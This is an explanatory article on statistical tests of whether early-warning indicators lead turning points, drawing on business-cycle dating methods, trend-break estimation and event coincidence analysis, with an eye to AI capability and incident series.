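# Testing whether early-warning indicators lead turning points in AI incident and capability series

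## What a leading-indicator test asks

A leading indicator is a series of measurements that tends to change direction before another series that people want to predict. Economists have used such indicators since the 1930s to anticipate recessions and recoveries. In a leading-indicator test, the analyst compares the dates at which the two series turned and checks whether the indicator turned first more often, or by a longer interval, than chance would produce. The same test could apply to proposed early-warning signals for artificial intelligence (AI), such as orders for computing hardware.

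### One downturn and one recession

In the early 1970s the US government's composite index of leading indicators was a weighted average of twelve series, including stock prices, building permits and new orders for durable goods. *On the Use of Leading Indicators to Predict Cyclical Turning Points* (Hymans, 1973) examines how this index behaved before the recession of 1957. The official record puts the index's peak in November 1956 and the start of the recession in July 1957, eight months later. The November peak could be identified only in hindsight, because the index then fell for two months, rose for two, fell in April 1957 and rose again in May and June, by which time it was back within 0.3 points of its peak.

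Even if the peak had been clear at the time, one downturn followed by one recession shows little, because a long enough search before any recession will find some downturn in the index. For a downturn to count as a warning of recession, the same sequence has to recur at other recessions, with a gap short enough to act on. The index must not turn down just as often when no recession follows, and its whole record has to be better than an unrelated series would achieve by luck.

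A café can illustrate the terms needed to state this exactly. A *time series* is a quantity recorded at successive dates, such as the café's weekly takings. A *turning point* is a date at which a series changes direction, at a peak or a trough, such as the week when takings stop rising and start to fall. Analysts need explicit rules to tell such a turn from one bad week. If the owner wants warning of slack times, takings are her *target series*, the series whose turning points she wants to anticipate. Table bookings might be a *candidate indicator*, a series that someone has proposed as an early warning but nobody has yet tested for a lead. The *lead* is the time from the indicator's turning point to the matching turn in the target. If bookings peak three weeks before takings, the lead is three weeks; if they peak after takings, the lead is negative.

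A lead can be too long to be useful. After the recession of the early 1990s, a leading index of employment in Connecticut rose for more than four years before the index of current employment followed. Banerji, Dua and Miller (2002), in *Performance Evaluation of the New Connecticut Leading Employment Index*, attributed much of the long lead to the target series, where an adjustment for trend had moved the trough from June 1992 to January 1996. An analyst can exclude such cases with a *coincidence window*, the longest gap at which an indicator's turn still counts as leading the target's.

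Once the window is set, two rates can be used to score an indicator, and they can give different results. The *precursor rate* is the share of target turns that had an indicator turn before them within the window. The *trigger rate* is the share of indicator turns that had a target turn after them within the window. An indicator turn with no target turn after it within the window is a *false alarm*. Moore (1983), in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, gives enough detail to work out both rates for downturns. He combined eight leading series, which he had chosen in 1950, into an index and followed it from 1948 to 1975. The index peaked 4 to 16 months before five of the six recessions and four months after the start of the sixth. It also declined in 1951–52, 1962–63 and 1966–67, when no recession came. With a window of 16 months, the precursor rate is five in six and the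 trigger rate is five in nine. All three extra declines fell in periods of slower growth, though, so they would not count as false alarms if the target were turns in the growth rate.

The modern version of the index still gives false alarms. In *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, Ozyildirim used it to forecast a recession beginning around the end of 2022 or early 2023. He was writing for the Conference Board, the business research group that now compiles the index. No recession came, and the group withdrew its recession signal only in February 2024, after 23 monthly declines in a row, according to Reuters' *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* (2024). The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Fell Slightly in January* (2026) still puts the index's lead at around seven months.

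### Where the indicator lists came from

The approach began in the late summer of 1937, during a steep recession. US Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, which statistical series would best show when the slump was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up a list in six weeks. They published it in May 1938, and the recovery began in June.

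In practice, the bureau cut each series into *phases*, the stretches between turning points, and recognised only two kinds, expansion and contraction. Finer divisions left too much to the investigator's discretion, according to *Cyclical Analysis of Time Series*, an NBER study of dating methods. In 1950 Moore added downturns to the upturns that Mitchell and Burns had covered, and sorted 21 series into leading, roughly coincident and lagging groups. From 1961 the Bureau of the Census published some eighty series every month. By 1973 Hymans thought interest in the leading indicators had grown faster than the objective evidence for them. The recent studies came mostly from the indicators' proponents, and most of the best outside work, some of it damaging, was over a decade old.

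The proponents checked their lists against new data. Moore had picked his 1950 series using records that ended in 1938, so the years from 1948 to 1975 were a fair test. At business-cycle peaks, his leading series turned first in 80 per cent of comparisons in the early period and 89 per cent in the later one. At troughs, the share fell from 81 to 71 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that the ordering persisted, but the comparisons cover only turns that occurred in the economy, and the 1950 study did not count false signals.

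As late as 2000, the literature still contained the complaint that no well-known method tested whether such leads were statistically significant, meaning too regular to attribute to luck. The complaint was fair about common practice, although Moore had used significance tests for his 1950 selection. Testing is difficult partly because turning points are rare. Connecticut's employment cycle averages about seven years, so an analyst with decades of monthly data may have only a dozen leads, and Banerji and colleagues point out that many standard statistical methods are hard to justify with so few.

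### What luck would look like

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a test tries to reject, here that the indicator's turning points carry no information about the target's. The *p-value* is the probability of a record at least as good as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a friend claims he can predict coin tosses. The null hypothesis is that he is guessing, and if he gets five out of five right, the p-value is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. A small p-value makes luck a poor explanation, but it is not the probability that the friend can predict tosses.

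Hymans's table of official leads shows how easily such a number can mislead. The composite index led all ten US turning points between 1948 and 1970, by one to nine months. If each lead were a coin toss, ten out of ten would have a p-value of 1 in 1,024. But the compilers chose the index's twelve series in 1966, when they had records through 1965, which covered eight of the ten turns. Only the 1969 and 1970 turns were new, and leading both would have a p-value of 1 in 4. Moore acknowledges that some series rank highest in one period by chance and are unlikely to do so in the next.

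The null hypothesis also has to include how often an unrelated series would turn, which a coin toss leaves out. An index that turns down often will nearly always have had a recent downturn when a recession starts. The simplest model is a *Poisson process*, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Moore's index turned down nine times in about 27 years, or once every three years. An unrelated index whose downturns followed a Poisson process at that rate would have about a 36 per cent chance of turning down at least once in the sixteen months before any given recession, so one such "warning" is very weak evidence that an index leads recessions.

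That calculation makes two assumptions. *Independence of turning points* means that one turn in a series does not make another more or less likely soon after. Business cycles violate this, because an economy cannot reach a second peak without a trough in between. *Stationarity* means that the statistical behaviour of a series, including how often it turns, stays the same over time. This can fail when technology changes. Mitchell and Burns had put inner-tube production on their list because it responded to car sales and tyre repairs, but tubeless tyres later replaced inner tubes, as Moore recounts. Stationarity can also fail when the makeup of the economy changes. *Cyclical Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) reports that US industrial production lagged at most business-cycle peaks between 1920 and 1937 but led at most of them between 1948 and 1981, perhaps because services had grown as a share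 of the economy.

### Why correlation does not settle it

A simpler procedure would be to shift the indicator forward by a few months and see how closely it tracks the target. Hymans tried a version of this. He regressed current economic activity on the twelve leading series, each shifted by its usual lead, with weights chosen to minimise the squared errors. The regression accounted for 99 per cent of the variance between 1948 and early 1972, and its typical error was slightly smaller than that of a similar equation using the published index alone (2.59 against 2.85). But five of the nine statistically significant weights were negative, which makes little sense for series that are supposed to rise before an expansion. The published index also generally did better than the regression in tests at turning points.

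A regression gives an error in an ordinary month the same weight as an equal error in the month of a peak. Because ordinary months vastly outnumber peaks, a regression can fit the series closely overall and still fit poorly at the turning points.

Tests of *Granger causality* have the same limitation. The analyst forecasts the target from its own past, adds the past values of a second series, and checks whether the forecasts improve. If past bookings improve the forecast of a café's takings beyond what past takings already give, bookings "Granger-cause" takings. The score usually covers all dates, so a series could pass by improving forecasts in routine weeks and still miss every turn. Banerji and colleagues quote a caution from Clive Granger, after whom the test is named, and Paul Newbold that a leading index is "intended only to forecast the timing of turning points". It is not meant to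 forecast the size of the coming swing or conditions between turns.

Connecticut's revised leading index, for example, had a median lead of ten months over the employment cycle, compared with six for the old index. But when Banerji and colleagues put either index into a forecasting model, the forecasts for 1991–93 and 1994–96 were, with one exception, no better than assuming no change. They suspect the unusual "jobless recovery" of those years was the cause. The ten-month lead should also be discounted, because the index's designers knew the past turns when they revised it.

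A forecast of next month's level concerns a single value, but a peak is a rise followed by a fall, so its probability depends on several successive values jointly. Kling (1987), in *Predicting the Turning Points of Business and Economic Time Series*, notes that standard least-squares prediction does not directly give probabilities for turning points. He credits William Wecker with extending the method to do this for a single series, and he extends Wecker's analysis to several series at once and to more sources of uncertainty, such as errors in the estimated coefficients.

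### Warning without causing

None of these tests establishes a cause, despite the name "Granger causality". A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Hymans describes the economic equivalent, in which a central bank tightens credit and this common cause affects orders, share prices and building permits before it affects total production.

An index built from causes may even give worse warning than one built from symptoms. Zarnowitz reports that the economist Frank de Leeuw tried to build a leading index from "prime movers" such as the money supply, federal spending and exports. The index missed the recessions of 1953–54 and 1960 and gave no signal of the 1981 peak. One weak index doesn't rule out the approach, but it shows that someone can know what drives a system without knowing when it will turn.

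The order of turns also doesn't show which series influences the other. Zarnowitz found that at all fifteen US downturns between 1887 and 1937, the typical *lagging* series had reached its trough before the typical leading series reached its peak. His explanation, which may well be right, is that rising interest rates and labour costs squeeze profits and discourage new orders. But when two series alternate between rising and falling, a trough in one will always come before some later peak in the other. Moore concedes that before the 1969 recession the lagging trough came nearly seven years before the leading peak, too long for the first to have had much effect on the second.

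### The question for AI

Orders for computing hardware or job postings for AI staff might warn of a change in the number of AI incidents or in AI capabilities. Zarnowitz observes that firms must order equipment before they can install it. Chips on order today may become the computing power behind later systems, which is a good reason to test hardware orders but doesn't show that they lead. Across the seven US recessions from 1948 to 1980, two series on job vacancies led business-cycle peaks by medians of seven and nine months but trailed troughs by a month or two. If AI job postings behaved the same way, they would give warning of slowdowns but not of accelerations, which are the main concern of most people worried about AI. A capability index that keeps climbing has no peaks to predict, so the analyst must look for turning points in its growth rate or for a *trend break*, a date when the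 growth rate changes lastingly, whether or not the series falls.

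## How turning points are found and dated

A lead is the gap between two dates, so it depends on the rules used to choose those dates. An analyst with two monthly series has to decide which ups and downs count as turning points and in which month each one falls.

### Two simple rules

The *calculus rule* puts a peak wherever growth changes from positive to negative, and a trough wherever it changes from negative to positive. Analysts often use it on yearly figures. *Some Econometric Analysis of Constructed Binary Time Series* (Pagan, 2005) points out that the rule finds too many turns in quarterly or monthly data, because growth can switch sign from one period to the next. People don't call such brief declines recessions, since they use the word for a decline that lasts.

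Under the *window rule*, a peak is a value higher than all others within k periods on each side, and a trough is a value lower than all others in that span. The usual choice is k = 5 for monthly data and k = 2 for quarterly data. With k = 1, the window rule gives the same turning points as the calculus rule, except when values tie.

The table applies both rules to an invented index of orders over 16 quarters.

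| Quarter | Index | Change | Calculus rule | Window rule (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | |
| 2 | 103 | +3 | peak | |
| 3 | 102 | −1 | trough | |
| 4 | 105 | +3 | | |
| 5 | 108 | +3 | | |
| 6 | 110 | +2 | peak | peak |
| 7 | 107 | −3 | | |
| 8 | 104 | −3 | trough | |
| 9 | 105 | +1 | peak | |
| 10 | 101 | −4 | | |
| 11 | 99 | −2 | trough | trough |
| 12 | 102 | +3 | | |
| 13 | 106 | +4 | peak | |
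| 14 | 105 | −1 | trough | |
| 15 | 109 | +4 | | |
| 16 | 112 | +3 | | |

The calculus rule gives eight turning points and the window rule gives two. Quarter 9, for example, is not a peak under the window rule because quarter 7 was higher.

Suppose this index is a candidate indicator, the target series peaks once, in quarter 8, and the coincidence window is four quarters. The indicator's peak in quarter 6 gives a lead of two quarters and a precursor rate of one in one under either rule. The trigger rate for peaks is one in one under the window rule but one in four under the calculus rule, which adds three false alarms.

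Neither rule takes account of how far the series falls. Camacho and Gadea (2022), in *Econometric methods for business cycle dating*, describe an alternative by Dupraz and colleagues that confirms a peak only once the series has dropped by a chosen percentage, and a trough only once it has risen by that percentage. In the example, a threshold of 5 per cent gives the same two turns as the window rule, but a threshold of 12 per cent gives none because the index fell only 10 per cent from its peak.

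### The Bry-Boschan procedure

Bry and Boschan (1971), in *Programmed Selection of Cyclical Turning Points*, turned the NBER's manual practice into a computer program for monthly data. The program has five main steps:

1. Replace extreme values, such as months with a big strike. A month is extreme if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from a 15-month weighted average called the Spencer curve.
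2. Compute a 12-month moving average and apply the window rule to it with k = 5. Peaks and troughs must alternate, so of two peaks in a row keep the higher, and of two troughs the lower.
3. Find the matching turns on the Spencer curve, which follows the data more closely, within five months of the first set. Drop any cycle that lasts less than 15 months from peak to peak or from trough to trough.
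4. Search again on a moving average of three to six months, with more months for noisier series.
5. Take the highest or lowest value of the original data near each remaining turn. Discard turns within six months of either end of the record, cycles shorter than 15 months and phases shorter than five months.

The smoothed curves show only roughly where a turn is, and the final date comes from the unsmoothed data. Bry and Boschan required this because long moving averages shift turns and "convert irregular fluctuations into smooth wavelike patterns". They added the five-month minimum for phases after finding that the averages could spread out the effect of a short strike until it looked like a business cycle.

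The program can still miss turns. In US coal production from 1914 to 1938, step 2 found eight peaks and ten troughs. It then deleted a trough in April 1935 because the 12-month average showed no peak in the preceding winter. The later steps search only near the remaining turns, so the program did not search 1935 again and left out that year's contraction, though it kept a brief one in 1934.

Bry and Boschan thought reasonable investigators could agree on the dates of turning points only by first agreeing on a set of detailed and sometimes arbitrary conventions, and they did not claim that their program discovers "true turns". When values tie, for example, the usual convention is to take the last one. This would matter for monthly counts of rare AI incidents, where ties are likely. Camacho and Gadea add that the minimum lengths are based heavily on the US business cycle, and that people who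 study anything else need to change them. The default program, applied to a few years of AI data, would rule out any cycle shorter than 15 months, whatever the data showed.

### Regime-switching models

A *regime-switching model* is used to infer the phase, which is not observed directly, from the data. In the model, growth comes from one of two probability distributions, one for expansions and one for contractions, and each phase tends to persist. The analyst estimates both distributions and how likely each phase is to continue, then computes the probability that each quarter belonged to a contraction.

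In *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, the economist James Hamilton uses average growth rates for US gross domestic product (GDP) of 3.9 per cent a year in expansions and −1.5 per cent in recessions, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points in both. He puts the chance of continuing into the next quarter at 94 per cent for an expansion and 70 per cent for a recession.

Suppose GDP shrinks at an annual rate of 2 per cent. With these values, that figure is 5.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. If the economy was certainly expanding in the previous quarter, seeing this figure raises the probability of a recession from 6 to 24 per cent. If the economy was certainly in recession in the previous quarter, the probability after seeing the same figure is 93 per cent.

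Later data also change the estimates for earlier quarters. If the economy shrinks at 2 per cent for two quarters running after a period of expansion, the second figure raises the probability that the first quarter was in recession from 24 to 51 per cent. Hamilton therefore waits for one more quarter of data before he assigns a probability to any quarter. He announces a recession when the probability passes 67 per cent, then works back to a starting date using a threshold of 50 per cent. In this example he would announce a recession only after a third quarter of decline, when the probability for the second quarter reaches 83 per cent. The thresholds are also conventions. Camacho and Gadea list a simple 50 per cent rule and a stricter one that requires three consecutive months above 80 per cent.

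Hamilton has published his index since July 2005, so his announcements can be compared with those of the NBER committee that dates US recessions, which are listed in *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. He announced the start of the 2007 recession two months after the committee did and the start of the 2020 recession seven weeks after, but he announced the end of both about five months before the committee. Two recessions are too few to establish a pattern.

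Harding and Pagan, in *A comparison of two business cycle dating methods*, found little reason to prefer regime-switching models to a Bry-Boschan-type algorithm, chiefly because the models are less robust. Data from the pandemic support their criticism. The GDP figure for the second quarter of 2020 was so extreme that it badly distorted the parameter estimates in Hamilton's regime-switching model, and he has kept the parameters fixed since then.

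### Level, deviation from trend, and growth

An analyst can apply these rules to the series itself, which gives the *level cycle* (the ordinary business cycle); to its deviation from a long-run trend, which gives the *growth cycle*; or to its growth rate, which gives the *growth-rate cycle*. Lenoël and Young draw the same distinction in their survey of turning-point indicators for the UK's Office for National Statistics.

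The next invented series rises in every quarter. Its trend, a straight line from the first value to the last, climbs about 4.3 points a quarter.

| Quarter | Level | Change | Deviation from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 0.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 109 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 115 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 124 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 127 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 129 | 2 | −0.9 |
| 9 | 132 | 3 | −2.2 |
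| 10 | 136 | 4 | −2.5 |
| 11 | 141 | 5 | −1.7 |
| 12 | 147 | 6 | 0.0 |

The level has no turning points. Growth peaks in quarter 4 and reaches its trough in quarter 8, whether measured in points or in per cent. The deviation from trend peaks in quarter 5 and reaches its trough in quarter 10.

A series' growth rate peaks before its deviation from trend does, because the deviation keeps widening for as long as the series rises faster than its trend, even after growth has begun to slow. An analyst who compared the growth rate of one series with the trend deviation of another would find a lead of one or two quarters here even if the two series were identical. A growth rate also peaks before the level does, because growth has to slow before it can turn negative. Analysts therefore need to transform the indicator and the target in the same way before measuring a lead.

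Deviations from trend also have the weakness that the trend depends on the period covered and the method used. If later data steepened the line in the example to 5.5 points a quarter, the peak would move from quarter 5 to quarter 4 and the trough from quarter 10 to quarter 11. According to Camacho and Gadea, the economist Fabio Canova found that the dates of growth-cycle turns depend on the statistical assumptions behind the trend. They also describe a different convention, which dates the peak to the point where the deviation falls back to zero, between quarters 7 and 8 in the example.

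Growth rates can be calculated without a trend line, which makes them attractive for a series that only rises, such as a capability index. But Bry and Boschan warn that random movements in growth rates are large compared with the cycle, so turning points are hard to date.

### Estimating a trend break

Bry and Boschan mention Milton Friedman's suggestion to date changes in slope by cutting the series into segments so that growth varies as little as possible within each one. The standard estimate of a trend break uses the same idea.

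Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out the method for regressions in general. In the simplest case, the analyst wants to find when average monthly growth shifted. For each candidate date, the analyst computes average growth before and after it, then adds up the squared differences between each month's growth and the average for its side. The analyst chooses the date with the smallest total. Hansen recommends excluding candidate dates in the first and last 15 per cent of the record, where one side would have too few observations.

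Some date will have the smallest total even if no break occurred, so the analyst also needs to test whether there was one. Because the test uses the most favourable of many dates, it needs a higher threshold than a test of one date fixed in advance. In small samples, the usual large-sample formula can also overstate the evidence for a break. When Hansen tested an equation that forecasts US GDP, that formula gave a p-value of 0.008. When he instead calculated the p-value by simulating data with no break, it was 0.106.

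The date also needs an interval around it. If the monthly errors are independent and equally variable, the method of the econometrician Jushan Bai gives a 95 per cent interval that extends in each direction by about

11 × σ² / δ² months,

where σ is the standard deviation of monthly growth around its average and δ is the size of the shift. If the shift is as large as σ, the interval runs 11 months either way. If the shift is half as large, the interval runs 44 months either way.

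Even these intervals may be too narrow. Elliott and Müller argued that Bai's intervals miss the true date too often when breaks are small or moderate, and they proposed a more cautious method. Hansen applied both methods to the fall in the volatility of US GDP in the 1980s, a break that is clear in the data. Bai's 90 per cent interval covered only the last three quarters of 1983, while the Elliott-Müller interval ran from late 1980 to late 1993. For the GDP forecasting equation, where the evidence of a break was weak, the Elliott-Müller interval was thirty years long and did not include the estimated date. Hansen is unsure whether such intervals are too wide, and advises computing both kinds.

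The estimated lead between two trend breaks is subject to the uncertainty in both dates. This will matter for the breaks researchers have reported in AI capability indices, because a lead of a few months means little if the uncertainty interval for either date spans years.

### How adjustments move a turn

The Connecticut coincident index, which tracks current employment in the state, shows how far a routine adjustment can move a turning point. Its original builders averaged the monthly growth of four series: total employment, nonfarm employment and two unemployment rates. They then followed a standard US Department of Commerce procedure and added a constant to each month's growth so that the index's long-run trend would match that of a target series.

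In the weak recovery of the early 1990s, the average grew only slightly each month, and the constant was negative. If the average grows by 0.05 per cent a month and the constant is −0.08, for example, the adjusted index falls by 0.03 per cent a month throughout the recovery. According to Banerji and colleagues, this downward drift delayed the trough from 1992 to 1996. Three of the four component series reached their troughs in 1992, and only total employment reached its trough in 1996. The procedure may also have given total employment too much weight, because it favoured smoother series.

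Adding the same constant to every month cannot move a peak or trough in the growth rate, and the old index's turning points in growth agreed with the revised record. To date the level cycle, Banerji and colleagues stopped relying on the index alone. They dated each component separately and chose a month close to both the median and the most common of those dates.

Adjusting a series can create turning points as well as move them. *The Australian Business Cycle* (2005), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, builds two indices by scaling a series of growth rates and then adding back an average growth rate. If the scaled swings are too large relative to the average, the index shows too many recessions. One scaling gave sensible results for the first index but too many recessions for the second, so the researchers scaled the second differently. The two indices then gave similar dates, partly because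 of this choice.

Plain smoothing has a similar effect. In the 16-quarter example, the average of the current quarter and the three before it peaks in quarter 7 instead of 6 and reaches its trough in quarter 12 instead of 11. An analyst who smoothed the target this way but not the indicator would add about one quarter to every lead.

### The wait for confirmation

The window rule can identify a peak only after k more periods have passed. In the 16-quarter example, the indicator's peak in quarter 6 can be confirmed only once the quarter 8 figure is available. The target peaks in that same quarter, so the two-quarter lead gives no advance warning.

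Subtracting a five-month wait for confirmation from the ten-month lead of Connecticut's new leading index over the employment cycle leaves five months of warning. The old index's six-month lead leaves one. Banerji and colleagues report much shorter leads over the growth-rate cycle, three months for the new index and two for the old, so an analyst would confirm the indicator's turn two or three months after the target had turned. The indicator could still be somewhat useful, because the target's own turn also takes five months to confirm.

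A smaller k shortens the wait but brings back the spurious turns that the window was meant to remove. The NBER's committee accepts a long wait to be sure. The twelve announcements the NBER lists since 1980 came 4 to 21 months after the turn, with an average delay of about 7 months for peaks and 15 for troughs. The committee has never changed a date it has announced. Late publication and data revisions add to the delay for anyone dating turns.

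Trend breaks take even longer to confirm. Leaving out the last 15 per cent of a 40-month record means the analyst cannot date a break to the most recent six months, and Hansen notes that the standard tests have little power to detect a break near the end of the data.

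## Testing whether the indicator turns first, and by how long

Suppose an indicator turned in the six months before five of a target's six turning points. To judge how strong that evidence is, an analyst needs to estimate how often an unrelated indicator would do as well, which requires a model of turning points that occur at random.

### Peaks as rare events

In 1985 the economist Salih Neftçi examined how far the local maxima of one series can predict turning points in another. He argued that the theory of high-level crossings was the right framework, defined a turning point precisely, and introduced a test of the predictive value of the US leading indicators.

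A series makes an *upcrossing* of a level when it rises through that level. If the values of a stationary monthly series follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the series is above 1 in about one month in six, above 2 in one month in 44, and above 3 in one month in 740. As the level goes up, upcrossings become rare and far apart. *Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes* explains that their number then approaches a Poisson distribution, provided that events in widely separated stretches of the record are nearly independent.

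This is because a Poisson distribution approximates any count with many opportunities and a small chance at each. In 120 independent months, the average number of months above level 2 is 2.7. The exact chance of no such month is 6.3 per cent, and the Poisson formula gives 6.5 per cent. The approximation fails at a low level, such as the mean. The series is above its mean in about 60 of the 120 months, and the variance of that count is 30, half that of a Poisson distribution with the same average.

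In real series, values from different months are not independent. For series measured at separate dates, *Poisson limit theorem for the number of excursions above high and medium levels* (2023) shows that the Poisson result still holds if the correlation between values falls fast enough as the time between them grows. For less extreme levels, the paper uses a *Poisson cluster process*, in which events arrive in groups.

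Turning points are peaks and troughs, so *Weak convergence of high level crossings and maxima for one or more Gaussian processes* (Lindgren, de Maré and Rootzén, 1975) is closer to the problem than results about crossings alone. It works out when the highest local maxima occur and how high they are. But a peak under the window rule need not be unusually high. With k = 5, the rule also keeps monthly peaks at least six months apart. If an indicator peaked eight times in 120 months, a Poisson process with the same average rate would put a third of its peaks less than six months after the previous one. The theory therefore supports a Poisson model for rare, extreme peaks, but for ordinary dated turns the model is an assumption that the analyst has to check.

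Using only extreme peaks also has a drawback, because the test could miss a close link between two series. Lindgren (1974), in *A Note on the Asymptotic Independence of High Level Crossings for Dependent Gaussian Processes*, proved that as the level and the length of the record increase together, the numbers of crossings in different series become independent, even if the series are highly correlated. Suppose two normally distributed series have a correlation of 0.9. When the first is 2 standard deviations above its mean, the second has a 32 per cent chance of being above that level too. The chance falls to 18 per cent at 4 standard deviations and 8 per cent at 6.

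### Counting coincidences

Event coincidence analysis uses the dates of events and a Poisson null hypothesis. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues developed it for climate research in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015), to test whether events such as floods come before events such as epidemics. *CoinCalc* (2016), which introduces free software for the method, notes that it ignores the size of events. It would therefore treat a slight dip and a collapse alike when applied to turning points.

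Suppose the record is T months long and contains N_A target turns and N_B indicator turns, and the coincidence window is D months. A target turn is a hit if at least one indicator turn falls in the D months before it, and the precursor rate is the number of hits divided by N_A. Three indicator turns in the window before one target turn still count as one hit. The trigger rate is the fraction of the N_B indicator turns that have at least one target turn in the D months after them.

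The next step is to estimate how many hits would occur by chance. For example, a record might cover 120 months, with six target turns, eight indicator turns and a six-month window.

1. If an indicator turn falls at random in the record, the chance that it lands in the six months before a given target turn is D/T = 6/120, or 5 per cent.
2. The chance that it misses those six months is 95 per cent, and the chance that all eight indicator turns miss them is 0.95⁸ = 0.663.
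3. The chance that at least one lands there is therefore p = 1 − (1 − D/T)^N_B = 1 − 0.663 = 0.337.
4. With six target turns, luck produces 6 × 0.337, or about two hits on average.

If hits at different target turns are independent, the number of hits follows a *binomial distribution*, as does the number of heads in a fixed number of tosses of a biased coin. Here there are six target turns, each with a 33.7 per cent chance of a hit.

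| Hits out of 6 | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.915 |
| 2 | 0.329 | 0.655 |
| 3 | 0.223 | 0.326 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last column gives the p-values. Five hits out of six would be unlikely to happen by chance (p = 0.019). Four out of six would be weaker evidence, because an unrelated indicator would do at least that well about one time in ten.

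The calculation for the trigger rate is the same with the two series swapped. An indicator turn has a 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5 per cent chance of being followed by a target turn within six months. If five different indicator turns came before the five target turns, the trigger rate is five in eight, with a p-value of 0.035. If one indicator turn came before two of the target turns, the trigger rate is four in eight, with a p-value of 0.14. The trigger rate and the earlier rate come from the same coincidences, so small p-values for both are not two separate pieces of evidence.

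### How the window changes the result

A longer window makes hits more common, but also easier to get by luck. The next table uses the same 120 months, six target turns and eight indicator turns.

| Window (months) | Chance of a lucky hit at each target turn | Average lucky hits | Hits needed for a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 3.4 | 6 |
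| 24 | 0.83 | 5.0 | not possible |

With a 24-month window, even six hits out of six would have a p-value of about 0.33. The analyst also needs to fix the window before looking at the leads. If she set D = 6 after seeing that the longest lead was six months, the p-value in the table would be too low.

Donges and colleagues also allow an extra lag. With a lag of five months and a window of six, an indicator turn counts only if it comes between 5 and 11 months before the target turn. This lag would suit an analyst who must wait five months to confirm a turn, because it excludes leads too short to give any warning. In the formula, T becomes T minus the lag, which here raises the chance of a lucky hit from 0.337 to 0.349.

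### When simulation must replace the formula

The binomial formula is an approximation. According to Donges and colleagues, it requires many events in both series and a window D much shorter than the average spacing of the events whose hits the analyst is counting. That spacing is T/N_A for the precursor rate and T/N_B for the trigger rate.

The spacing of target turns matters because their windows can overlap. If two target turns are three months apart, a single indicator turn can count as a hit for both, so the two hits are not independent. Windows are also shorter near the start of the record, where a target turn in month 4 has only four months before it instead of six. Allowing for these shorter windows in the example lowers the average chance of a lucky hit from 33.7 to 32.9 per cent.

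The example meets the formula's conditions only loosely. Its window is 6 months, while target turns are 20 months apart on average and indicator turns 15, and it has only six target turns and eight indicator turns. The 24-month window in the last table does not meet the conditions at all, so its figures are only rough. Donges and colleagues compared the formula with simulations and found that it tends to overestimate both the expected rate and its standard deviation when the conditions are not met.

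In the simulation, the analyst places six target turns and eight indicator turns at random over the 120 months, counts the hits, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of runs with at least as many hits as the real data. This estimate has sampling error. If the true p-value is 0.019, about 19 runs in 1,000 will have at least five hits, but another 1,000 runs could easily give 15 or 23. More runs reduce this error and take little extra computing time.

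Simulation can also drop the Poisson assumption, for example by keeping a minimum distance between peaks. Dropping it is important if turns cluster or the event rate changes over the record.

### Floods and epidemics

Donges and colleagues tried the method on an international disaster database with 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemic outbreaks from 1950 to 2009. They counted coincidences within each country, added them up across countries, and compared the totals with 1,000 simulations that kept each country's number of events but randomized the dates. Pooling across countries helps when each pair of series has few events.

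About 20 per cent of outbreaks had a flood in the same country within the month before, and about 7 per cent of floods had an outbreak within the month after. The number of coincidences is roughly the same in both cases, around 240, but the rates differ because the database has three times as many floods as outbreaks. Both rates were significant at the 99 per cent level. Yet as a warning of an epidemic within a month, a flood would be a false alarm about 93 per cent of the time. A small p-value shows that the null hypothesis fits badly, but it doesn't measure how useful the warning would be.

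The results for longer windows are harder to interpret. Coincidences were significant for windows of up to about three months and for windows of 9 to 13 months, but not in between. The researchers warn that floods and epidemics in tropical countries both cluster in the rainy season, so a flood in one rainy season could coincide with an unrelated outbreak in the next. Their null hypothesis assumes that events are spread evenly through the year, so rejecting it could mean that floods help to cause epidemics or only that both are seasonal. The researchers also caution that changes in how countries report disasters could bias the data.

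### The lead profile

Event coincidence analysis treats a one-month lead and a six-month lead the same if both fall within the window. Anirvan Banerji of the Economic Cycle Research Institute devised a test called the *lead profile*, which uses the length of each lead. It builds on a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1935.

The null hypothesis is that the indicator has no tendency to turn before or after the target, so a lead of eight months is as likely as a lag of eight months. Suppose an analyst has matched five pairs of turns and found leads of 8, 5, 3, 6 and −1 months, where −1 means the indicator turned a month after the target. Each of the five numbers could have had either sign, so under the null hypothesis all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs are equally likely.

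The actual leads add up to 21. The only other combination of signs with a total that high is all five positive, which adds up to 23. Making the smallest positive lead in the actual data negative as well would lower the total to 15. So 2 of the 32 combinations have a total of at least 21, and the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06.

A lead greater than zero may still be too short to use, so the analyst repeats the test for longer minimum leads. To test whether the lead is longer than two months, she subtracts two from each lead, leaving 6, 3, 1, 4 and −3, which total 11. Four of the 32 sign combinations now total at least 11, so the p-value rises to 4/32.

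| Is the lead longer than | Leads after subtraction | Combinations at least as good | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 8, 5, 3, 6, −1 | 2 of 32 | 0.06 |
| 1 month | 7, 4, 2, 5, −2 | 3 of 32 | 0.09 |
| 2 months | 6, 3, 1, 4, −3 | 4 of 32 | 0.13 |
| 3 months | 5, 2, 0, 3, −4 | 8 of 32 | 0.25 |
| 4 months | 4, 1, −1, 2, −5 | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |

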